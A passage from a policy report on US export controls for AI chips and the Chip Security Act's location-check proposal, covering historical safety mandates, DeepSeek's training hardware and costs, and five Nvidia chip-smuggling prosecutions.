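The double-hull rule did not fit the accident very well. Henry Marcus, the MIT professor who chaired the scientific study, said the impact would have pierced both hulls of the *Exxon Valdez*, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC: Double Hulls Not a Sure Cure for Tanker Spills*. The rule was still reasonable, since a later National Academies review concluded that well-designed double hulls significantly reduce spills from collisions and groundings. But some of the new ships could become unstable while loading, because regulators were still using design guidelines written for single hulls. Double hulls also could not explain the fall in US oil spills between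 1991 and 1995, because the first forced retirements of single-hull tankers came only in 1995. The committee attributed the fall more to better inspections and to owners' fear of paying for a spill.

Opponents had warned about the expense. The National Academies estimated that a double-hulled tanker costs 9 to 17% more to build, but the total extra cost came to about ten cents per barrel of oil carried. The United States had failed to win international agreement before passing its own law, but it got most of what it wanted two years later, in 1992, when an amendment to the international treaty on ship pollution required double hulls on new tankers. Acting alone worked because shipowners wanted access to American ports. Buyers of AI chips depend on American suppliers in a similar way, though that dependence would weaken if Chinese chips improve.

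### Automatic brakes for trains

Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and stops it automatically if the engineer passes a red signal or goes too fast. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, recommended studying automatic train control. Regulators resisted for decades, and in 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that the costs still outweighed the direct safety benefits.

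In 2005 a freight train hit a parked one in Graniteville, South Carolina, releasing chlorine that killed nine people. The accident helped bring about a rail safety bill. The House passed its version in October 2007 and the Senate passed another on 1 August 2008, according to Peterman's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (2008). Six weeks later a commuter train ran into a freight train at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, killing 25 people and injuring 102, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive Train Control System* (2026). Investigators blamed the commuter train's engineer, who had apparently missed a red signal while texting.

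President Bush signed the law on 16 October, 34 days after the crash and at the end of a 38-year campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) credits the crash with speeding up the process. The crash can't be credited with much more, because both chambers had already voted for a rail safety bill and only had to agree on one text.

The railroads then missed the end-of-2015 deadline to install train control, which regulators expected to cost about $14 billion. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Train control would have prevented the derailment. Yet in October Congress gave the railroads three more years, and up to two more to those that met certain conditions. The prospect of railroads shutting down lines they could not legally run influenced Congress more than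 the new deaths did. In December 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was working on all 57,536 required miles.

The mandate covered about 70,000 miles of track when it became law, but regulators later exempted lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. Companies that lose the vote on a requirement can still win major concessions in the years regulators spend writing the details. This applies strongly to the Chip Security Act, which leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department.

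### Tracking for airliners

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Its transponder had stopped, but a satellite terminal on the aircraft kept answering automatic signals for hours. Investigators used the timing of its replies to estimate the aircraft's distance from the satellite, the same principle as a location check on a chip. These estimates narrowed the search only to a long arc across the Indian Ocean.

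The proposal to track airliners was about five years old when MH370 disappeared. After Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, searchers took almost two years to find the main wreckage, and French investigators recommended studying a requirement for airliners to transmit their position regularly. After MH370, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, took up the idea. In November 2015 it adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. In March 2016 it added a stronger standard requiring new large aircraft to automatically report their position every minute when in distress.

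Many airlines could meet the 15-minute standard with equipment they already had, and it took effect on time in 2018. The distress standard needed new equipment, and ICAO postponed it twice, from 2021 to 2023 and then to 2025. A rule that chipmakers could satisfy with new software would probably face fewer delays than one that required redesigned chips.

The loss of flight MH370 led to a new aircraft-tracking rule even though no one had been shown to be at fault. Malaysia's investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine why the aircraft was lost. But not knowing where it had gone was a large part of the harm in this case, and tracking addressed that directly. The case is weaker evidence about how Congress acts, because ICAO's governing council can adopt a standard without having to attach it to a bill.

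### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The closest historical parallel to chip smuggling had a different result. In 1987 Americans learned that two companies in allied countries had breached Western export controls by helping the Soviet Union obtain advanced milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. US officials said the Soviet navy was using the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. How much they helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

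Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban both companies' products. Congress ultimately passed milder sanctions in August 1988 as part of a large trade bill. For three years, these banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred the parent companies from federal contracts. American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts had lobbied hard against broader sanctions.

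The culprits were clear, Congress was angry and a bill was available to carry a new measure, but no law came out of it requiring machine tools to reveal their location. Kingdon's theory explains this by the fact that Congress had no such proposal in front of it. Stone's theory explains why sanctions seemed sufficient. The companies had broken the rules deliberately, so legislators punished them. A technical remedy was plausible, since Japanese toolmakers later fitted some exported machines with sensors that lock the controls if anyone moves the machine.

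### A checklist for the chip debate

Four cases cannot prove that any combination of conditions guarantees a rule, and starting from rules that exist makes events look more powerful than they are. The failures within the cases are better evidence. The tanker spills of the 1970s did obvious damage, and reformers had a proposal and a president's support, but they still lost. Five questions are worth asking about each event in the chip debate:

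- Is the harm visible? An estimate of lost military advantage is much easier to dispute than a list of victims or a photograph of an oiled beach.
- Is there a clear culprit? This helps a campaign for equipment rules only if people also blame a missing safeguard. Otherwise prosecution or sanctions may satisfy them.
- Is there a ready proposal that fits the harm? It has to seem likely to have helped, even if engineers have doubts. A location check fits a smuggled chip well and a rented one badly.
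- Is a bill available? The best sign is a bill that both chambers have nearly finished and that leaders want to pass for other reasons.
- Is the opposition weak or divided? A large company that breaks ranks, or a White House that changes sides, may matter more than another round of public anger.

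## What did the DeepSeek releases change?

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, which the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. In January 2025, its newest model suddenly became popular, and Nvidia's shares fell in response, causing the largest one-day loss of value for any company in US stock market history. Members of Congress asked how a Chinese company had built such a model despite US export controls. By mid-May, both chambers had before them the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. DeepSeek probably trained its famous models on chips that Nvidia had sold legally, which location checks would not have prevented, so the bill's timing is weak evidence that DeepSeek led to it.

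### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. V3 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. To reduce computation, it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each fragment of text.

The company described the training in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the chip with a slowed link that Nvidia made for China. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours, a GPU hour being one chip running for one hour, so the work would have kept the whole cluster busy for about 57 days. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

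2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000.

In its paper on V3, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run would have cost $5.6 million on rented chips, and noted that this excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product, and puts DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. That outside estimate includes machines that High-Flyer also uses for trading, so the cost of V3 probably lies between the two figures.

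R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 by having the base version of V3 attempt problems in subjects such as maths and coding, and rewarding it when the final answer was right. R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American school maths competition, against 79.2% for o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier.

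The first version of the R1 paper gave no computing figures, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. That total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100s. Press accounts, such as CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, often attributed the $6 million to R1, but nearly all of it was for V3.

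### The market fall of 27 January

By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's study *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, erasing $589 billion in market value, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. That was more than twice the previous record loss of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the September before. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* puts the loss at $593 billion and adds that the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Some investors feared that developers who could train good models so cheaply would need fewer chips.

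Little of this information was new when attention to DeepSeek suddenly grew. The V3 paper, which included the $5.6 million figure, had been public for a month, and specialists had followed DeepSeek for even longer.

The DeepSeek releases visibly hurt only shareholders, so they served mainly as a symbol in Kingdon's sense. Some politicians quickly took this to mean that export controls had failed and were pointless, while others took it to mean that the controls had been too loose and needed tightening.

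### The response from January to April 2025

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, took the second view. On 29 January its Republican chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They argued that DeepSeek's use of the H800 showed how slowly the government updated its controls, because Nvidia had designed that chip to fall just outside them. They asked the White House to consider controls on the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China, and rules against federal purchases of Chinese AI systems. They also wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless they cracked down on shipments to China, but did not request location checks.

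Singapore came up because it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, up from 9% two years earlier, according to The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* (2025). The lawmakers acknowledged that, according to Nvidia, most of those shipments went to users elsewhere. The figure therefore supported a fair complaint that the paperwork gave little indication of where chips ended up, but it did not show that any had reached DeepSeek. The Commerce Department was reportedly looking into whether any had (Fox Business, *US reportedly investigating whether China's DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*).

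Other members of Congress proposed broader measures. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed banning all imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China. *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a note by the law firm Mintz, lists his bill with two others on investment and technology transfer. All three were in committee in late April. As Mintz describes them, none would have required a check on the chips themselves.

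The committee published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April. Three of its four main findings covered the user data that DeepSeek sends to China, the censorship of its answers, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The fourth was that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained in circumvention of U ..." (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Nine days later, the committee stated as fact in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that chips "were illicitly diverted" to the company.

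Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia on 16 April, asking who its customers were in China and several other Asian countries. They reasoned that DeepSeek's ability to build leading models suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist". Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

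The committee's recommendations were fairly conventional. Mintz lists stronger export controls, more money for BIS and incentives for insiders to report violations. CyberScoop also reports a recommendation to ban federal agencies from using Chinese models. Neither outlet mentions location checks, so the committee may not have asked for them.

The administration restricted the H20 in the same month. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, dates the licence requirement to 15 April and puts its cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion. This is the policy change that DeepSeek most plausibly influenced, because the lawmakers had asked for it eleven weeks before. The timing doesn't prove it, though. The committee had long argued for frequent updates to the controls, so DeepSeek at most sped up a change that people in Washington already wanted. The administration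 allowed sales again in July. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that Moolenaar, the committee's chair, objected by pointing to DeepSeek's roughly 30,000 H20s. Six months after R1, he was still using DeepSeek mainly to argue about which chips Nvidia could sell.

### How location checks came into it

In early May, Representative Bill Foster said he would introduce a bill to make chipmakers verify the location of their chips. Krishnamoorthi supported him and called on-chip location verification "one creative solution we should explore to stop this smuggling", according to Reuters. The Chip Security Act followed within days.

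The sponsors based their public case on smuggling. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, presents the act as a way to keep chips from "adversaries like Communist China". In the House sponsors' announcement, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Foster pointed to "advanced AI chips being smuggled into China", and another statement blamed shell companies and smuggling networks. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) also described the bill as meant to address reports of smuggled chips.

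The blurb for S&P Global's podcast interview with Foster, *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), draws a more direct link to DeepSeek. According to the blurb, reports of smuggled chips emerged after "news about DeepSeek", and Foster's bill would address the smuggling. This is the producers' wording, and it connects DeepSeek to the bill through smuggling.

The January letter and April report had more people than arguments in common with the House bill. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, who signed the letter and released the report, introduced the bill with Huizenga and Foster, according to AI Frontiers. They already had a proposal to draw on, because IAPS had published its paper on the timing method in 2024, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts, since policy entrepreneurs had an existing remedy and DeepSeek gave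 them a larger audience for it.

*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a later paper by ASF and GeoComply, makes the most explicit case for location checks based on DeepSeek. It cites a news report that DeepSeek had used thousands of banned Blackwell chips, and treats this as evidence that chips are "still slipping through the cracks". GeoComply sells location technology, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound if the report is true. However, the argument depends on chips that did not exist when DeepSeek trained V3.

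### Legal chips or smuggled ones?

If DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s it bought while Nvidia was allowed to sell them, then the US government's mistake was to allow the sale, and the remedy is a lower performance threshold. A location check would have found those chips in China, where Nvidia had meant them to go. A check could have helped only if DeepSeek relied on diverted chips.

DeepSeek's papers are the main evidence for the legal explanation. The company had a reason to name legal chips, so its claim alone is not enough. But the V3 paper contains a lot of engineering detail that would be odd in a cover story. It describes a flaw in how the H800 adds low-precision numbers, how DeepSeek's engineers worked around it, and how they tuned the traffic between chips to their cluster's link speeds. The reported cluster size is also plausible, since Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had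 access to about 10,000 H800s, nearly five times as many as it says it used.

Nvidia's records also support DeepSeek's account of which chips it had. In a January 2026 letter, Moolenaar told the Commerce Department that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support in using its H800s, and quoted Nvidia on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). He meant this as a criticism of Nvidia. The quotation proves less than the headline suggests, because DeepSeek used almost the same phrase about its own work in the V3 paper, and somebody at Nvidia may have been repeating it. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published, Moolenaar accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner" and that no public information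 at the time identified DeepSeek as a military contractor.

The committee's figure of 60,000 chips comes from SemiAnalysis, and its breakdown is weaker evidence of large-scale smuggling than the total suggests. Patel and colleagues estimated 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would be H20s, which matches the 30,000 that Moolenaar cited. High-Flyer's A100s bring the total to 60,000.

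| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, not since October 2022 |

On these numbers, about a sixth of the chips would have needed a licence that DeepSeek was very unlikely to get. The committee described tens of thousands of chips as "currently restricted" from export to China. That was true on 16 April, but most of the chips in the estimate were types that Nvidia had earlier been free to sell there.

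The 10,000 H100s are therefore the part of the estimate that matters for location checks. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had them but published no evidence. They also thought that DeepSeek's chips were spread over several places, so some of the H100s could have been outside China. Limited support came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get H100s, as Notebookcheck reports. The official spoke anonymously, and Nvidia denied the claim, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. An invoice or a list of serial numbers from a DeepSeek data centre would be far stronger evidence, but it still would not show that DeepSeek had trained R1 on smuggled chips, since it could have used them for other work.

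For V3 and R1, the legal explanation is clearly better supported. Gregory Allen, who directs AI research at CSIS, concluded in Gulf News' *DeepSeek's AI model tests limits of US restrictions on Nvidia chips* that R1 was a "lagging impact of the failure" of the October 2022 controls, and he expected the stricter October 2023 rules to start working soon. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in 2024, when he said his company's problem was chip bans, not money.

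Legal chip sales can still indirectly strengthen the case for location checks. Each time BIS bans a chip that Chinese companies used to buy openly, those companies have more reason to smuggle it or rent it abroad. Tighter sales limits therefore make tracking more useful, and a lawmaker could reasonably respond to R1 by supporting both. Even together, the two measures would leave a gap. The House Select Committee on the CCP later found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets around the controls through the cloud, and location checks address neither.

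### Reactions to DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, then a theorem-proving model and an updated R1 in May, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper by researchers who built on its models. None of these releases caused a sell-off comparable to January's. The public also lost interest in DeepSeek's own service. ChatGPT soon regained its lead in Apple's App Store, and the share of traffic to DeepSeek's models that the company handled itself fell every month, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief*, although the models remained popular on other companies' servers.

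Washington's interest lasted longer but became less tied to new releases. In his January 2026 letter, Moolenaar wrote that Commerce should rigorously enforce its licensing rule that H200s sold to China must not serve military purposes, even if that ended such sales entirely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Shortly before DeepSeek released its next major model, a senior administration official said that the company had trained it on banned Blackwell chips, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. With R1, by contrast, concern about the chips came after the model's release.

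The White House was more cautious. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek's notoriety was not enough to get the company listed, which is a much simpler step than requiring a new feature on every exported chip.

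DeepSeek was meanwhile becoming less dependent on American hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could realistically process 3 to 5 trillion fragments of text a day for DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a study of how closely DeepSeek and Huawei work together. A US location requirement would not apply to Huawei's chips, so it would reveal less about DeepSeek as the company uses more of them.

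By the autumn of 2026 lawmakers were worrying more about Americans using Chinese models than about the chips behind them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for limits on federal use of Chinese AI in their first letter, almost 21 months earlier. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a long joint report on Chinese models, with recommendations under five headings. None of the headings was about chips; they ranged from building an American alternative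 to punishing the illicit copying of American models.

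## What do the US smuggling prosecutions show?

Nobody has proved that DeepSeek trained its famous models on smuggled chips, but there is much better evidence of smuggling by others. From August 2025 to December 2026, the US Justice Department charged 14 people in five main cases with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China or trying to. At least three have pleaded guilty. The largest case strongly supports location checks based on timing, because the alleged smugglers fooled human inspectors with tricks that would not have worked on a chip's digital signature. The smaller cases offer weaker support because, in at least two of them, some chips went first to buyers inside the United States, and the Chip Security Act would not cover those sales.

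### The five cases

| Announced | Defendants and alleged role | Chips and value | Alleged route | Outcome by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the exporter ALX Solutions | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against both |
| November 2025, Florida | Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owners of a front company; Brian Raymond, supplier; Jing Chen, co-conspirator | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against all four; guilty plea by a Tampa man |
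| December 2025, Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global, exporters; Fanyue Gong, relabelling; Benlin Yuan, inspections | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | US warehouses, then China and Hong Kong | Guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global; not-guilty pleas by Gong and Yuan |
| March 2026, New York | Wally Liaw, co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, its Taiwan manager; Willy Sun, broker; Sam Shao, financier, added in December | Servers with H200s and B200s; purchases of about $2.5 billion | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Guilty plea by Sun; not-guilty plea by Liaw; Chang at large; charges against Shao |
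| October 2026, California | Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Charges |

Most of what prosecutors say about these schemes is still unproven, but the guilty pleas are firmer evidence. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before the Justice Department made their case public. Sun pleaded guilty a year later to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The third plea came from a Tampa man who had used a fake real estate office, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026).

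According to Converge Digest, a technology news site, the $2.5 billion in the New York case is the value of the server purchases involved in 2024 and 2025. Many reports instead give it as the value of the chips diverted to China. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They may well believe that much of the rest also went there, but they have tied only the $510 million to particular weeks.

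### How the chips left approved hands

The alleged smugglers bought their chips through ordinary sales and lied about the destination. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no licence at the time, so the simplest method was to name a recipient there. In the first California case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments by ALX Solutions to freight companies in those two countries. The freight companies never paid ALX, which instead received money from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

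Lui allegedly used the same route on a larger scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. According to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), prosecutors say he gave American manufacturers false papers naming permitted users. In January 2024 he ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a buyer in China allegedly had them by March.

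In Florida, the defendants allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor as a front, though it never took part in a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says they received more than $3.89 million from China. Raymond, who supplied the chips, owned an American distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs, according to Fortune (2025). If the charges are true, the seller who should have questioned a real estate company's order for AI chips was part of the scheme.

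Those charged in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly disguised the chips as well. Gong's workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

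The New York case involves insiders at Super Micro Computer, a large manufacturer that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Liaw was on its board. Prosecutors say that Liaw, Chang and Sun routed servers to China through an unnamed Southeast Asian company, according to Fortune (2026). Some contained B200 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. After the real servers left for China, the group allegedly had thousands of non-working copies ready for inspection. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, describe surveillance video of workers using hair dryers to loosen the labels on real servers and move them to the dummies. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro and treat it as the company the defendants deceived.

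On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shao, a Chinese national, to the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants acted partly for Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of Nvidia's November scandal, and for its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of direct involvement.

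### Where the schemes ran into trouble

The Justice Department's announcements of the three 2025 cases describe its evidence but not the tip or discovery that started each investigation, so it is hard to say which kind of enforcement works best. The announcements do show some of the points at which the alleged smugglers had difficulty.

In the ALX case, export and business records were enough to raise investigators' suspicion because they showed goods going to one set of companies and money arriving from another. Investigators then searched the company's office and found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia. In Florida, law enforcement stopped two of the four exports, so someone was monitoring them by then. In Operation Gatekeeper, federal authorities detained some of the equipment, and Yuan allegedly directed discussions about what story would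 get it released.

The evidence against Lui includes an email from March 2024 in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The arrest came about two and a half years later. American investigators may not have learned of the email until much later, but within weeks of the servers' disappearance, at least one government had been told where they were.

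Audits performed poorly in the Super Micro case. The company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors allege that the machines on display were dummies. They also allege in the indictment that one auditor was away with a buyer in Southeast Asia at the time. Commerce Department inspectors visited in December. A recording from the night before allegedly shows Sun and others moving serial-number stickers, and Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm when he answered the inspectors' questions. The arrests came three months later. Super Micro's board then hired a law firm to advise its independent directors on an investigation, Fortune reported in April 2026.

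### Would a location check have caught them sooner?

The Chip Security Act was introduced too late to stop most of these shipments. Even if it had become law on the day Cotton introduced it, Commerce could have waited until early November 2025 to require the first checks, and nearly all the chips in these cases had already been shipped by then. A fair test of whether such checks would stop smuggling has to assume they were in place when the chips were sold.

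The New York case is the best evidence for timing checks. A dummy server can fool an auditor who counts boxes and reads stickers, but it would fail a timing check because it has no working chip to sign a landmark server's request. The real chips in China would either have answered too slowly to show they were in Southeast Asia or not answered at all. Relaying the signal through a computer in Malaysia would not have helped the smugglers, because it would still have had to travel to China and back.

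The buyer could have claimed that the servers were in storage and switched off. That excuse might have worked for a few weeks, but not for thousands of machines over several months. An inspector could also have asked to see some of them running. Regular checks would probably have revealed a problem during the summer of 2025. Prosecutors did not charge anyone until March 2026, ten months after half a billion dollars' worth of servers had allegedly left for China.

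The same case reveals a serious weakness in the amended act. The June 2026 amendment would accept audits in place of timing checks, and the alleged smugglers got past an audit with replicas and hair dryers. A better audit would have switched on the servers and read the chips' identifiers. If Commerce accepts a simple count, the act could become law and still miss a similar scheme.

A location check would probably have caught Lui's 27 servers too. The manufacturer's papers gave a destination in Malaysia, so a reply from China would have contradicted them within weeks. No one had approved a particular building, but under the later versions of the bill, a check only has to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. The papers for the ALX shipments named Singapore and Malaysia, and a check would also have shown that those chips were somewhere else, if they had the necessary software.

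That condition matters much more in the Florida and Texas cases. Janford allegedly bought its chips from a distributor in Alabama, and some of the buyers in Operation Gatekeeper said the goods were for American customers. The act would cover exports and later transfers abroad, but not domestic sales. A smuggler who hides the export will not ask the manufacturer to turn the check on, so the check would work only if Nvidia put it in every chip, including those for American customers. Nvidia might do that anyway, since a single version of its firmware would be simpler to maintain. But someone would also have to monitor chips that were supposed to be in Alabama or Texas, and the act does not assign anyone that job.

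In the Florida case, the only chips that reached China were 400 A100s, and the timing method might not work as well on them as on the newer H100. Law enforcement stopped the H100s and H200s before they reached China. A location check would have added nothing for those chips, since it can only reveal diversion after a chip has arrived and someone has switched it on.

The false labels in the Gatekeeper case, by contrast, would not have affected a timing check, because a chip marked SANDKYAN still has the key that Nvidia gave it. If Nvidia had been monitoring chips sold in the United States, it could have identified Hsu's exports as soon as their new owners connected them to the internet. If the owners had never connected them, Nvidia would have had a list of chips that had not responded and a reason to contact the customer.

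The cases also count against letting companies certify their own chips, another option in the June amendment. That option is meant mainly for American companies, as ALX, Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade all were. They might not have met the requirement to keep continuous control of the chips. But a company willing to falsify export papers would presumably falsify a certificate too, so Commerce would need a way to distinguish companies like Microsoft from companies like Janford, a real estate company in Tampa.

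Checking customers more carefully before a sale might have caught some schemes earlier and more cheaply. ALX's payments did not match its shipments, and anyone who looked up Janford could have asked why it needed a supercomputer. The licence requirement that BIS extended to Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026 should force more of these questions, although EconoTimes reports an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. The strongest objection is that these checks depend on honest sellers, while a signal from the chip does not. Prosecutors say that Raymond and Liaw, who were best placed to know the customers, took part in the schemes.

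No location check would have helped if Megaspeed had kept its servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to the same Chinese customers.

### How the cases entered the debate in Congress

The bill came before the arrests, so the prosecutions cannot explain why it was proposed. Its sponsors were already blaming smugglers in May 2025, and the first of these five cases became public in August. The prosecutions gave the bill's supporters names and shipments to cite. Before that, supporters had relied mostly on press reports.

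In November 2025, Representative Moolenaar called the Florida case the "latest example" of Chinese attempts to get around US export controls and said it showed the need for a law requiring location verification, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. The case was poor evidence for his bill, since it involved old chips, a domestic sale and two shipments that existing enforcement had stopped. It was still a natural choice, because it was new and had a memorable front company.

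Operation Gatekeeper, announced less than three weeks later, involved far more money and newer chips. It got less attention than it might have, because the president approved sales of the H200 to China the same day. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, as The Wire China pointed out. A lawmaker who wanted to use the case had to explain why smuggling the chip to China was so dangerous when China would soon be able to buy it.

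The Super Micro charges came at a better time for the bill's supporters. Federal agents arrested Liaw on 19 March 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March. Bloomberg Government linked the two in its headline. The case probably made it harder to oppose the bill in public that week. It probably had little effect on the text, because the committee's version has the same one-year deadline as a draft from the previous July.

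The bill still allowed audits instead of location checks a week after prosecutors had described a warehouse full of fake servers. Supporters cited smuggling as a general reason to act and paid less attention to how this scheme had worked. In Stone's terms, the Justice Department told an intentional story, and Moolenaar added that a safeguard was missing. People could accept either account without asking which safeguard would have worked.

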